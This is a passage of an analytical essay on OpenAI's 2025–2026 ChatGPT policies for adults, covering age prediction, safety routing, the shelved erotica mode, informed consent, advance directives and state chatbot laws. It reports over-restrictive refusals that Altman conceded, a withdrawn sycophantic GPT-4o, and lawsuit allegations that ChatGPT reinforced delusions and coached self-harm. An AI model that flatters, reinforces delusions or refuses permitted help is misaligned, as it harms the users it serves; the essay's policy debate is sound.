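To treat adults and teenagers differently, OpenAI has to tell them apart. Its *Building towards age prediction* (2025), published the same day, said the company was building software to estimate whether a user is under 18. When the software was unsure, ChatGPT would treat the person as a minor, and adults would have to prove their age "to unlock adult capabilities". Altman acknowledged that asking for identity documents was a privacy compromise for adults but called it worthwhile.

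### The switching of GPT-4o conversations

Earlier that month, OpenAI had announced that it would use its reasoning models for "sensitive moments". If ChatGPT detected signs of acute distress, it would pass the message to one of these models, even if the user had chosen a different one. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, and OpenAI said they followed its safety rules more consistently.

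In late September, people who had selected GPT-4o noticed that a different model was answering some of their emotional messages. Many were already angry with OpenAI for removing GPT-4o in August, when it launched GPT-5, though it had brought the model back for paying subscribers after an outcry. Now they complained that harmless remarks triggered the switch, that no on-screen notice appeared, and that they could not turn the switching off.

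Nick Turley, who led ChatGPT, replied on X that OpenAI was testing a safety routing system. He said that the system chose a model for each message separately, that any switch was temporary, and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. OpenAI kept the system, and it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

OpenAI had reason to be wary of GPT-4o in such conversations because it had withdrawn an overly flattering version in April. The switch also has advantages over a refusal, since in case B a model less inclined to agree with the man could continue the conversation, which is roughly the approach that Morrin and colleagues' evidence supports.

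The woman in case A might experience the switch differently. She may have chosen a model because she likes the way it talks, and just after she writes that the thoughts are back, a model with a different manner replies. Turley's assurance helps only users who already suspect a switch. An on-screen notice saying that a different model had written the reply, and why, would take OpenAI little effort and would address the complaint about secrecy, though not the one about control. Less than two weeks after Altman had promised adults wide freedom, OpenAI was overriding a choice of model that some of them were paying for.

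### The two posts of October 2025

On 14 October Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health. He admitted that this had made it "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems", as Sherwood News reported. He said OpenAI had now "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases".

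According to the text quoted in PinkNews' *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss* (2025), the post also said that within weeks users would be able to have a ChatGPT that acted like a friend, "but only if you want it". In December, once age checks were more widely in place, OpenAI would allow "even more, like erotica for verified adults".

The relaxation of mental-health restrictions applied to users in general, or at least in most cases, and only the erotica required proof of age. Readers noticed the erotica first, and Altman complained the next day that he had meant it as one example of freedom for adults.

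In a follow-up on 15 October, Altman wrote that "we are not loosening any policies related to mental health". He said OpenAI would still forbid things that harm other people and would treat users in a mental-health crisis "very different from users who are not". It would also try to help users achieve their long-term goals "without being paternalistic". Most of the follow-up appears in Futurism's *Sam Altman Pushes Back on OpenAI's Foray Into Smut*.

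The two posts, which The Independent set side by side, are hard to reconcile. Altman may have been talking only about teenagers when he ruled out any loosening, since that sentence comes between two about protecting minors. Or he may have meant that OpenAI would keep its rules but apply them less clumsily, so that they restricted fewer people without mental-health problems. A less generous explanation is that he backed down when criticized.

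OpenAI made the fixed rules in its Model Spec stricter that month, which fits the idea of keeping the rules and applying them better. But Altman's announcement did not list the restrictions he wanted to relax, so adults could not check whether he had kept his word.

| | Adult content | Mental-health protections |
|---|---|---|
| 16 September 2025 | Flirtation for adults who ask | Help with fiction that depicts a suicide, but no instructions by default |
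| 14 October 2025 | Erotica for verified adults in December | Restrictions relaxed "in most cases" |
| 15 October 2025 | Promise repeated | No loosening of policies; people in crisis treated differently |
| Position in autumn 2026 | No launch date for erotica | Fixed rules on self-harm and delusions still in place; fewer caveats since March |

The two halves of the policy also have separate histories. Michigan Public (2024) reported in May, well before the mental-health restrictions, that OpenAI was exploring whether it could responsibly allow sexual and other mature material. Joanne Jang, who helped write the document in question, said that people should have "maximum control" as long as they did not break the law or violate other people's rights. The argument then was about deepfakes and pornography and had little to do with whether someone in distress could turn down a hotline number.

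How the policy applies to the woman in case A depends largely on what Altman meant by a crisis. If any mention of suicidal thoughts counts, she has been in a crisis for years and never gets the promised freedom. If a crisis means an intention to act or a loss of contact with reality, she is not in one and could fairly expect ChatGPT to leave the number out. The man in case B would be in a crisis by any sensible definition.

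Altman's phrase about long-term goals doesn't settle the matter either. It resembles Conly's argument that people often make choices that don't serve their own aims. Helping a man pursue his long-term goals against what he is asking for tonight is paternalistic in the ordinary sense of the word, even if the company says it is acting "without being paternalistic." It may still be right in case B.

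### Adults placed in teen mode

PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that OpenAI was already moving some users to a restricted version of ChatGPT in November 2025 and telling them by email. OpenAI announced the general rollout of its age-prediction software on 20 January 2026 in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). The software considers the account's age, the user's stated age, their usual active hours and how they use ChatGPT over time. If it estimates that the user may be under 18, ChatGPT cuts back several kinds of content, including graphic violence, romantic role play and depictions of self-harm.

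An adult the software mistakes for a teenager may therefore lose the help with fiction that Altman used as an example of adult freedom. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults in this position, some of them paying subscribers. One Reddit user called the system a "great way to force people to upload selfies", and another threatened to delete their account if OpenAI asked for a selfie.

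TechRadar suggested that late-night use might make an adult more likely to be mistaken for a teenager. OpenAI confirms only that time of day is one of the signals it uses to estimate age, and it doesn't say which hours suggest a user is under 18. If TechRadar is right, a woman who writes at 2 a.m. because she can't sleep is more likely than most adults to be put in teen mode.

Being mistaken for a minor could affect her beyond a filtered story. Under the plan Altman described in September 2025, OpenAI would try to reach the parents of a suicidal user under 18 and, failing that, would contact the authorities if harm seemed imminent. Several things would have to go wrong at once for police to visit a 34-year-old under a rule meant for minors. But some adults already avoid crisis lines because they fear such a visit, and a mistake about age would create another way for it to happen.

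An adult whose account is put in ChatGPT's teen version can leave it by proving their age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a help page current in November 2026, says that this move can happen even after years as an adult account. The user then gets an email and a prompt to verify. Persona, an outside company, asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, depending on the country. It deletes them within seven days and gives OpenAI a date of birth or an estimated age, but no image. After that, OpenAI stops predicting the person's age. An adult who prefers not to verify can keep using the teen version.

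Neither the launch post nor the help page says how often the software is wrong. The only available figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which says the software classed about 12% of minors as adults "at times". Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says "at one point" instead, so the rate may have fallen since. At 12%, about 12 million of the roughly 100 million minors the report counted each week would be treated as adults.

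This figure concerns minors, while adults complain about the opposite error. A stricter setting catches more teenagers but also more adults, and software that looks for suicidal intent has the same tradeoff.

If 700 million of 800 million weekly users are adults and the software mistook 5% of them for minors, 35 million adults would be placed in teen mode. Alongside the 88 million minors it had correctly identified, they would make up more than a quarter of the people there. The 5% is an assumption, and OpenAI's real rate could be much lower, but even a 1% error rate would affect 7 million adults.

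Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns on children and media, later tested whether the system would detect teenagers using adult accounts. It registered accounts as adults and, over a week, sent 982 messages with signs of a teenage user, such as references to middle school and puberty. Some stated that the user was 13. According to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an 'unacceptable risk' to young users*, ChatGPT acknowledged the ages in its replies but never moved the accounts to teen mode.

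The test doesn't yield an error rate, because a week may be too short for software that looks at habits over time, and messages from the same few accounts are not 982 independent trials. But a system that can overlook a user who says she is 13 is a weak basis for asking a 34-year-old for a passport.

### How the adult mode stalled

According to the Journal's report, as retold by The Decoder, Altman published his first October post hours after OpenAI announced an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, and he gave his own staff no warning. When OpenAI briefed the council on the planned "adult mode" in January 2026, all its members objected. They thought that AI-written erotica could make people emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to access adult mode. One member pointed to users who had died by suicide after becoming attached to the chatbot, and warned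 that OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach".

OpenAI told the council that it meant to go ahead with its plan, which allowed erotic text but not erotic images, voice or video. Some employees also worried about compulsive use, a drift towards more extreme material and the loss of real relationships. Ryan Beiermeister, who ran product policy and had raised concerns about the plan, lost her job early in 2026. OpenAI says this had nothing to do with her objections and cites an allegation of discrimination, which she calls "absolutely false", according to TechRadar.

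By then OpenAI had missed the promised December launch, and the new date was the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the launch again, saying that other products came first. Later that month it confirmed to the Financial Times that the project was on hold indefinitely, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). OpenAI wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Staff had objected, and investors saw considerable risk for a small return. In September 2026, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the project still had no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic requests.

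The council's main objection involves both halves of the slogan. A chatbot that plays a lonely adult's lover is providing adult content and may also worsen the user's isolation. Age checks address the concern about adult content but not the isolation. The trials of companion chatbots gave mixed evidence on dependence, and none of them tested erotica.

Estimates of how many people are exposed to the risk are also poor. Vantage Point Counseling Services surveyed 1,012 US adults and found that nearly one in three had had an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot (mentioned in Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*, 2025). That is hard to believe, given that KFF found some months later that only 9% had ever discussed personal mental-health concerns with an AI tool.

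Doing research before deciding seems sensible, but OpenAI should have done it before the announcement. An adult who wanted erotica can still complain that OpenAI withdrew something legal because of harms that nobody has measured. *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* (Thubron, 2026) notes that a rival chatbot, Grok, already offers such material. Still, the hold is easier to defend than a refusal to talk at 2 a.m., because going without erotica from ChatGPT is unlikely to put anyone in danger.

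### ChatGPT for Teens and the limits left out for adults

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, now the default version for users aged 13 to 17. It tightens the limits on self-harm, eating disorders, violence, dangerous activities and sexual content, and it must not suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. Parents who link their accounts can receive alerts in certain high-risk situations.

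In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, the technology writer Mike Elgan (2026) treats the launch of a chatbot that doesn't pretend to care for anyone as an admission. He argues that if OpenAI can make such a chatbot, it knows that the pretence is harmful and leaves it in place for adults because it pays.

The argument works for only some of the teen limits. A rule that stops the chatbot from claiming to have feelings takes almost nothing from the user, since such claims are at best unproven. If the rule is good for a 17-year-old, it is hard to see why it would be insulting to her at 18. But tighter limits on discussing self-harm, if applied to adults, would shut out the woman in case A, along with nurses and novelists. OpenAI switches all these limits on or off together, by age. An adult who wanted a chatbot that never claimed to love him but would still discuss suicide frankly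 would need to be able to choose each limit separately.

Later in 2026 OpenAI announced tighter limits on conversations about violence, which apply to adults too. According to Chip.pl's *OpenAI dba o bezpieczeństwo czy po prostu umywa ręce?* (2026), ChatGPT would no longer give details about the weapons used in mass attacks or how the attackers got them, and in extreme cases it could end the chat. If a user kept returning to the idea of hurting others, OpenAI could temporarily block the account.

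This is consistent with the promise to adults, because Altman had excluded harm to others from the start, and even Mill would allow restrictions to prevent it. But it came as legal pressure was growing. In October, eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI, alleging among other things that ChatGPT reinforces delusions and had coached users to harm themselves or others, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). Such pressure gives OpenAI strong reasons to restrict adults further, despite its promise to treat them like adults.

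### Motive, evidence and the cost of proving age

Altman's defence is that no setting will suit everyone. When Elon Musk told people to keep their loved ones away from ChatGPT, Altman answered that Musk sometimes called it too restrictive and at other times too relaxed. He said that nearly a billion people use it and that some of them "may be in very fragile mental states", as Futurism reported. He is right that this is difficult, because any single level of caution will be too high for many users and too low for some. That is a good argument for letting the level vary between people, which the slogan seemed to offer but adults still mostly lack for mental-health protections.

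Critics of the October announcement suspected a commercial motive. 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary* linked the announcement to reports that OpenAI was losing cash, and Fortune (2025) noted that sexual content was among the first things that drew people to AI tools. Some of the evidence came from Altman himself. In August 2025 he said he was proud that OpenAI had not added a "sex bot avatar", the sort of feature that would "juice growth", and two months later he announced erotica. The Journal reported that he had also suggested erotica would help growth and revenue.

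OpenAI would probably have launched the project if it cared only about usage, so shelving it counts against the simplest version of this suspicion. But investors disliked the risk, so the decision doesn't show that OpenAI acted out of concern for users. Financial interests can also lead a company to add restrictions. Chip.pl thought the new limits on violence were mainly meant to protect OpenAI from legal claims. An adult therefore can't tell much about whether a given rule is good for her from the company's financial interests, and would learn more from evidence of the rule's effects.

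OpenAI offered little evidence when it claimed to have mitigated the serious mental-health issues. Defector asked what the company based that claim on, and how long it would have to go without another death before the claim was credible. Senator Josh Hawley mocked the idea that ChatGPT had been restrictive at all.

Later in October, OpenAI published some support for Altman's claim that it had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues," his stated reason for relaxing the restrictions. The company estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced the rate of replies that fell short of its own standards in difficult mental-health conversations. Like the company's test of long conversations from the same month, this estimate covered only replies, and OpenAI did the measuring. The evidence supports saying that the replies improved, but Altman claimed more than that.

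A fairer test of that claim would compare outcomes among adults before and after the relaxation, or at least use an independent audit of the replies. It should also count the people whom the earlier restrictions hurt. Altman conceded that those restrictions made ChatGPT worse for many users who had no mental-health problems, and a company that measured only dangerous replies would miss that harm.

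Adults whom the software wrongly places in teen mode lose some privacy, because they have to show their face or passport to Persona, a company they did not choose, to get back the access they had before. OpenAI's safeguards are meaningful, since it never receives the image and Persona has to delete it, but the published terms have not always matched. PiunikaWeb reported a promise of immediate deletion, while the current help page lists seven days. TechRadar understood that OpenAI would learn only yes or no, but the help page mentions a date of birth.

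For most users the age check is a nuisance. Someone who has told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts has more to lose, because the check attaches a confirmed date of birth to an account that holds some of the most private things she has written. People in her position may also be the least willing to go through it. Biometric Update made a separate objection, that if OpenAI can work out users' ages from data it already holds, it could have protected minors earlier. That objection concerns OpenAI's past conduct and doesn't affect how intrusive the selfie is now.

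### Why proof of age does not establish capacity

Age is a workable test for access to erotica. Altman compared it to the age limits on R-rated films, and the comparison is reasonable up to a point. Society lets adults watch such films without checking whether each of them is in a fit state, because a bad choice usually does them little harm and interviewing every viewer would be absurd.

Age verification works much less well for mental-health protections. The people in cases A and B are both 34, and Persona would confirm this from their driving licences within minutes. The check would not show whether the man can weigh the advice to sleep or whether the woman has a plan. Being adults gives them only the legal presumption of capacity, which a clinician could rebut on a particular night.

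The investor Mark Cuban made a similar point when he criticised the plan for erotica. He doubted that OpenAI could keep minors out, and he was also not sure "that it can't psychologically damage young adults", since nobody yet knew how addictive chatbots could be. People can still form unhealthy attachments after they turn 18. Psychosis and mania also often begin in early adulthood, so the first years after users are old enough to pass an age check may be among the riskier ones for some of them.

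Altman said that OpenAI would treat people in a crisis differently whatever their age, so software still checks a verified adult's messages for signs of danger. The software makes many mistakes when danger is rare, and an adult can't correct them by showing a document. She can send a selfie to Persona if she thinks the software has her age wrong, but if she thinks it has wrongly flagged her as in crisis, she can only say so in the conversation, and the model may still treat her as if she were.

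Proof of age doesn't test capacity, although defenders of the policy can rightly say that nobody has a better test, since a company can't employ enough clinicians to interview a million people a week. The woman in case A could upload her passport and still get the hotline number she had declined.

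## What informed consent can and cannot change

Proof of age shows OpenAI that the woman in case A is an adult, but not whether she knows how ChatGPT responds to suicidal thoughts or has agreed to it. Informed consent would show both, so it could settle parts of the dispute that proof of age cannot.

### Five elements of consent

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp examine five elements of consent.

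- Disclosure: someone tells the person what matters to the decision.
- Understanding: the person grasps it, including what it means for them.
- Voluntariness: nobody controls the decision through force, manipulation or overwhelming pressure.
- Capacity: the person is able to make this decision at this time.
- Authorisation: the person actively permits a particular thing, which is more than going along with it.

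Faden and Beauchamp also distinguish two senses of consent. The first is a real decision to authorise something. The second is whatever an institution's rules accept as consent, such as a signature on a hospital form. A patient who signs the form without reading it has consented only in the second sense, and so has nearly everyone who clicks "I agree" on a website.

| Element | Terms-of-service click | Age check | Settings menu |
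|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Full, but deep in a long document | Only about the check itself | Good if each option explains its effect |
| Understanding | Rare | Nobody tests it | More likely, especially with examples |
| Voluntariness | Weak: accept everything or leave | Mixed: verify or stay in teen mode | Strong if refusing carries no penalty |
| Capacity | Presumed | Presumed from age | Presumed, even at 3 a.m. |
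| Authorisation | One click for dozens of unrelated rules | For the use of identity data | For one specific thing |

Clicking to accept terms of service is the worst form of consent of the three. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictional social network whose terms required them to give up their first-born child as payment, and 98% of them missed the clause. An age check is better at establishing age, but an adult who sends Persona a selfie has not agreed to anything about hotline numbers.

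A settings menu can meet all five conditions, provided people find and understand it. *A Checklist for Trustworthy, Safe, and User-Friendly Mental Health Chatbots* (Haran, Thatikonda and colleagues, 2026) rated Woebot, a chatbot for mental-health support, well on transparency but found that users had to search for crucial information. In *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues, 2026), 13 people aged 18 to 24 took part in a two-day design workshop. They wanted a chatbot to state from the outset what mental-health support it could give, but they struggled to grasp what a safeguard looks like in practice. The group was small, but the result suggests that the early disclosure Tang and colleagues' participants asked for may not be enough.

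Ni and Yang propose "anticipatory consent", in which a chatbot that detects that someone wants emotional support would explain its role and safety limits before the conversation turns sensitive, much as a therapist does in a first session. They haven't tested this. The explanation would also come too late for someone who first opens the app in the middle of a crisis, when their capacity to consent is most doubtful and they least want to read about safety rules.

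A concrete example would probably help more than a general statement. A menu could display, "If you write that you wish you were dead, ChatGPT will talk with you and leave out the crisis line unless you mention a plan," followed by one question to check that the person has understood. Hofmann's comprehension check would work well here because understanding is the element of informed consent that software can most easily test.

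### What consent permits and what it doesn't require

Gerald Dworkin's definition of paternalism applies only when the other person has not consented, and Cholbi likewise holds that an act is not paternalistic if the person consented to it. The same sentence from a chatbot can therefore be paternalistic or not, depending on whether the user consented to it. If the woman in case A asked last month to see the hotline number whenever she mentioned a plan, the chatbot that shows it tonight is following her judgement instead of replacing it. Her request also answers Shiffrin's objection, at least while the woman still stands by it.

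Actual consent is also better than a guess about what people would agree to. Dworkin's argument for brief interventions against suicide relies on such a guess, and defenders of compulsory treatment often hope that patients will be grateful afterwards. Priebe and colleagues (2009) interviewed people a year after English hospitals had admitted them against their will, and only 40% thought the admission had been justified. A company can ask its users what they would endorse while they are well.

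Consent permits someone to act but does not oblige them to. In 2005 the Court of Appeal in England ruled, in Leslie Burke's case against the General Medical Council, that patients can refuse a treatment but cannot make a doctor provide one that the doctor thinks is clinically wrong. Similarly, a chatbot company may decline to give suicide instructions to an adult who understands exactly what they are and consents to receiving them.

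The user in case A wants the chatbot to leave something out, which is closer to refusing a treatment than to demanding one. That gives her a stronger claim than someone who demands that it supply something. The comparison is imperfect because a phone number is a much smaller imposition than an injection, and the company may have a legal duty to display it.

Consent also covers only the person who gives it. A man who agrees to have an AI confirm his suspicions about his mother can't consent on her behalf to the danger this creates for her.

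The most difficult feature of consent is that people can withdraw it. This causes little trouble for the woman in case A, who can ask for the number back at any time, but it is a serious problem for the man in case B. Suppose that while well he asked the chatbot to keep urging rest whenever he stopped sleeping. If he can cancel the arrangement on his fourth night awake, it fails in the situation it was made for. If he can't, the chatbot is relying on permission he says he no longer gives.

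### Advance directives and Ulysses arrangements

Psychiatry has dealt with this problem for decades. In an advance directive, a person who is well gives instructions for their treatment during a later crisis. The instructions may cover which drugs have worked before, which hospital to avoid, whom to phone and who should look after pets. Some people also ask clinicians to follow the directive even if they themselves object during the crisis. Psychiatrists call this a self-binding directive or a Ulysses arrangement, after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas while he listened to the Sirens.

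The law treats such arrangements cautiously. The Netherlands has legally recognised self-binding directives since 2008. In England and Wales, an adult with capacity can refuse a treatment in advance, but doctors can override most refusals of psychiatric treatment once the person is detained under the Mental Health Act.

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel et al., 2021) analysed survey answers from 565 people in the UK with bipolar disorder, 82% of whom endorsed self-binding. Most of these supporters said this was because their thinking became distorted when they were ill. The respondents were volunteers, so people who distrust psychiatry may be missing. Even so, the result weakens the assumption that holding someone to an earlier wish must be an imposition from outside.

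Trials have tested a milder arrangement, the crisis plan. For a joint crisis plan, a patient and the clinical team meet with an independent facilitator and write down what should happen if the patient becomes ill again. In a French version, trained peer workers, who have had mental illness themselves, helped people write advance directives. Each trial mainly tested whether the plans reduced compulsory hospital admission or treatment.

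| Trial | Participants | Compulsion with a plan | Compulsion without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues, England, 2004 | 160 | 13% | 27% |
| Thornicroft and colleagues, England, 2013 | 569 | 18% | 20% |
| Tinland and colleagues, France, 2022 | 394 | 27% | 40% |

The difference in the largest trial was small enough to be due to chance, and Thornicroft and colleagues suspected that many clinicians had not engaged properly with the planning meetings. Molyneaux and colleagues (2019) pooled five trials that predated the French one and found that crisis plans cut the risk of compulsory admission by about 25%. In the French trial the gap was 13 percentage points, or one fewer person compulsorily admitted for every eight who received help writing a directive. This is fairly good evidence that planning ahead reduces coercion when care providers take part.

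The trials of advance planning are much weaker evidence for chatbots than for clinical care, because in the trials someone sat down with the patient, and a service could later read the plan and act on it. They also didn't compare following a directive over a patient's objections with giving way to those objections, so they support advance planning but don't show that self-binding works.

### Which wish should govern

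Neither a person's latest wish nor the one they made while well should always take priority. If the latest wish always did, the man in case B could cancel his own safeguard because of the illness it was meant for. But always holding people to what they chose while well would take away their ordinary freedom to change their minds. Someone who agreed in January to reminders about a helpline may no longer want them after a terrible call with it in March.

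A better rule considers whether the person had capacity when she expressed each wish. A competent adult can revoke an earlier instruction, however sensible it was. If she lacks capacity now, the instruction she wrote while competent should be followed, as long as she wrote it with this kind of situation in mind. A chatbot usually can't tell whether someone has capacity, so it should also weigh the harm a wrong guess could do. For the man in case B, this favours keeping to the instruction he gave while well.

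Requests for more help need no such test. If the woman in case A asks for the hotline number at 3 a.m., the chatbot should give it to her immediately, whatever her setting is.

Requests for less protection could take effect after a delay, as they already do at online gambling companies in Britain. A lower deposit limit applies at once, but a customer who wants a higher one has to wait 24 hours and confirm the change. Gamblers can also use a national scheme called GAMSTOP to exclude themselves from all licensed sites for at least six months, and they can't end the exclusion early.

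A 24-hour wait would outlast almost all the spells of severe suicidal intent in Coppersmith's phone surveys. It would do much less for mania, which psychiatrists normally diagnose only after symptoms have lasted a week. The man could confirm the change the next day, with more conviction. A month's wait might outlast the episode, but it would also let software that can't assess people bind those who had changed their minds for good reasons. One compromise would be to let him choose the length of the wait while he is well.

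Even a perfect arrangement would bind only one chatbot. Unlike Ulysses, who could not get off the ship, the man in case B can open a competitor's app.

### OpenAI's Trusted Contact

Trusted Contact is the main protection in ChatGPT that an adult has to opt into. It is well designed by the standards of consent. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the person the user names receives an explanation of the role and has a week to accept. OpenAI publishes a sample alert, so both people can see what it would and wouldn't reveal. The feature works on personal accounts in most countries, but not in shared workspaces such as those employers provide.

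OpenAI describes no way for the user or the contact to trigger an alert. Only the monitoring software can start the process, and staff review a conversation for this purpose only after ChatGPT has warned the user. OpenAI aims to finish the review in under an hour.

That hour raises the problem of withdrawal again. The user can remove the contact in settings at any time, but OpenAI does not say whether doing so after the warning stops the alert. If it does, the user can still withdraw consent after the warning. If it doesn't, the user can't withdraw consent for an hour or so, and OpenAI should tell people that before they enrol. The woman in case A might reasonably want either version.

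The user also consents only to the message, not to what the contact does after reading it. OpenAI's sample alert suggests that a contact who is worried about immediate safety should call emergency services, the outcome some users fear most. OpenAI recommends that users talk to the person before adding them as a contact, and this conversation is the place to agree on whether the contact should call the police. Nothing else in the product is as close to the planning meetings in the crisis-plan trials.

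The feature does nothing for the man in case B unless he talks about suicide. OpenAI's help page doesn't mention alerts for mania or delusions, though a message to his sister on the second sleepless night might help him more than any reply from the chatbot.

Perhaps few adults know the feature exists. An NPR reporter who used ChatGPT had never seen a notice about it, and neither had the reporter's editor or several other users they asked. When a producer set up a new account in September 2026 and asked the voice version directly about the feature, it first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature didn't yet work in voice mode and that ChatGPT "may" mention it to someone typing about suicidal thoughts. The company reported good adoption but gave no numbers.

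People should hear about the option to choose a contact before they are in crisis. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that OpenAI would ideally offer it to everyone beforehand. Participants in focus groups run by the psychologist Ursula Whiteside wanted to choose someone "while they were thinking clearly". Jennifer Lockman, another psychologist, doubted that a chatbot's prompt would persuade people who have told nobody about their suicidal thoughts, because they often believe they are a burden.

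Nobody outside OpenAI has published a test of whether the alerts arrive when they should. Common Sense Media found that a related feature, the parent alerts in ChatGPT for Teens, often warned parents late, or not at all, after conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to Income Magazine's *OpenAI restricţionează informaţiile despre arme oferite adolescenţilor prin ChatGPT*. The adult feature may perform differently, but a person who relies on it should know that the absence of an alert does not prove that all is well.

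### One preference on four evenings

Suppose the woman in case A, on a good day, saves this instruction: "Do not repeat hotline numbers unless I mention a plan." It is specific, she knows what she is declining, and she has written her own exception. Under the main positions in the dispute, the chatbot would treat it as follows.

| Evening | Consent first | Soft paternalism | Firm clinical limits | Harm reduction |
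|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | No number | No number | No number | No number |
| Passive thoughts | Talk without the number | Ask about a plan; if there is none, talk without the number | Ask, and check again if she changes | Talk, ask about safety, and look for a step she would accept |
| A stated plan | Give the number, as she instructed; stop if she withdraws the instruction | Urge emergency help while her capacity is in doubt | Urge emergency help whatever she says | Urge emergency help, ask what stands in the way, keep talking |
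| Signs of mania | Say what worries it, then follow her current wishes | Suggest rest and a clinician; delay any loosening of settings | Do the same, and refuse to encourage grand plans | Suggest rest and help her contact someone she trusts |

On the calm evening, she complains that a meeting nearly killed her. Everyone agrees that she doesn't need a hotline number, but her instruction may not stop one from appearing. A classifier outside the model isn't given her preferences, so it could still display a crisis banner. To honour the setting, a company would have to pass it to every part of the product that can show a hotline number. A calm evening like this is also the right time for the chatbot to ask, perhaps twice a year, whether the instruction still suits her.

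The instruction matters most when the passive thoughts return. Someone who puts consent first would simply follow it. A soft paternalist would ask her one question first, which doesn't break the instruction because she declined phone numbers, not questions. The chatbot also needs her answer to know whether her own exception applies. For the same reason, a defender of firm clinical limits can accept the setting here, provided the chatbot keeps watching for a change.

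On the third evening she says she has a plan. Her exception now applies, and under all four positions the chatbot should give her the number. The positions differ if she replies that she no longer wants it. The consent-first view treats this as a new instruction from an adult. The other three give more weight to what she wrote on the good day, because she foresaw this situation and because severe intent often passes within hours. Their argument is better, so the chatbot should keep urging her to get immediate help, though it can vary what it suggests and ask what would make it possible for her to get help.

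The word "plan" will prove too narrow before then. She might say she has been giving her things away, or that she can't promise to be here tomorrow, and neither is literally a plan. A chatbot that waited for the word would follow the instruction but miss its purpose, which was to distinguish a familiar wish from a real danger. It should treat preparation or a new intention to act as falling within her exception, and the menu should have made that clear to her.

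The instruction she saved does not apply on the fourth evening. She has slept very little for three nights, feels magnificent and wants to resign from her job by email before dawn, but she mentions no suicidal thoughts. The chatbot can still suggest sleep or a call to her therapist. If she also tells it to delete the exception about plans, a soft paternalist would wait a day or more before making the change. A consent-first critic could object that plenty of people, including parents of newborns, sleep very little for three nights and feel oddly cheerful. The chatbot should therefore ask what has been keeping her awake. If she says it is a baby, the delay has done her almost no harm.

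### What the law lets an adult decline

The law may prevent a company from honouring the instruction even if it wants to. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) prohibits an operator from running a companion chatbot without a protocol that includes referring users to a crisis service if they express suicidal ideation. This applies to both adults and minors, and the statute contains no opt-out. It defines a companion chatbot partly by whether the system can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so a general-purpose product such as ChatGPT probably qualifies. Bass, Berry & Sims' *California Companion Chatbot Bill* warns that the law may cover chatbots not designed for purely social use.

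The statute requires an operator to provide "a notification" when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, but it doesn't specify how often. The request "Never show me a hotline number" conflicts with that duty as worded, but a chatbot might be able to honor "Do not repeat hotline numbers" by giving the number once and then leaving it out. A cautious lawyer might still read the statute as requiring a new notification each time the user expresses suicidal thoughts.

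The penalties give operators a reason to read the statute cautiously. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation plus legal fees, but an adult who receives twenty unwanted referrals has no comparable claim under the statute. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many referrals they issued, but not how many people had asked them to stop.

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, an amendment that OpenAI supported, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). It replaces the rules for known minors with much stricter ones. National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* explains that an operator must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections for children. The children's defaults switch off persistent memory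 and limit use to two hours a day. An operator that applies them to everyone can change them only for a user it actually knows is not a child. An adult using such a service could lose a preference that the chatbot had only remembered from an earlier conversation, which is a good reason to store such preferences as account settings.

Other states have followed California or gone in a different direction.

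| Law | Whom it covers | Protection that reaches adults | Can an adult opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Users of companion chatbots, defined broadly | Crisis referral | No provision for it |
| New York's companion law, November 2025 | Users of chatbots that simulate a lasting relationship | Crisis referral; regular reminders that it is AI | No provision for it |
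| Illinois's therapy law, August 2025 | Anyone offering therapy in the state | Ban on therapy by AI alone | No; consent matters only for some uses by licensed professionals |
| Oregon SB 1546, from January 2027 | Users of companion chatbots, defined more narrowly | Detection of suicidal thoughts and a crisis referral | Lawyers' summaries mention none |
| Washington HB 2225, from January 2027 | Users of companion chatbots, defined broadly | Crisis protocol that also covers eating disorders | Lawyers' summaries mention none |

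New York requires companion chatbots to detect suicidal thoughts and refer people to crisis services. It also requires the reminders every three hours during long conversations (MultiState, *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, so companies there have less reason to fear lawsuits from individual users under it.

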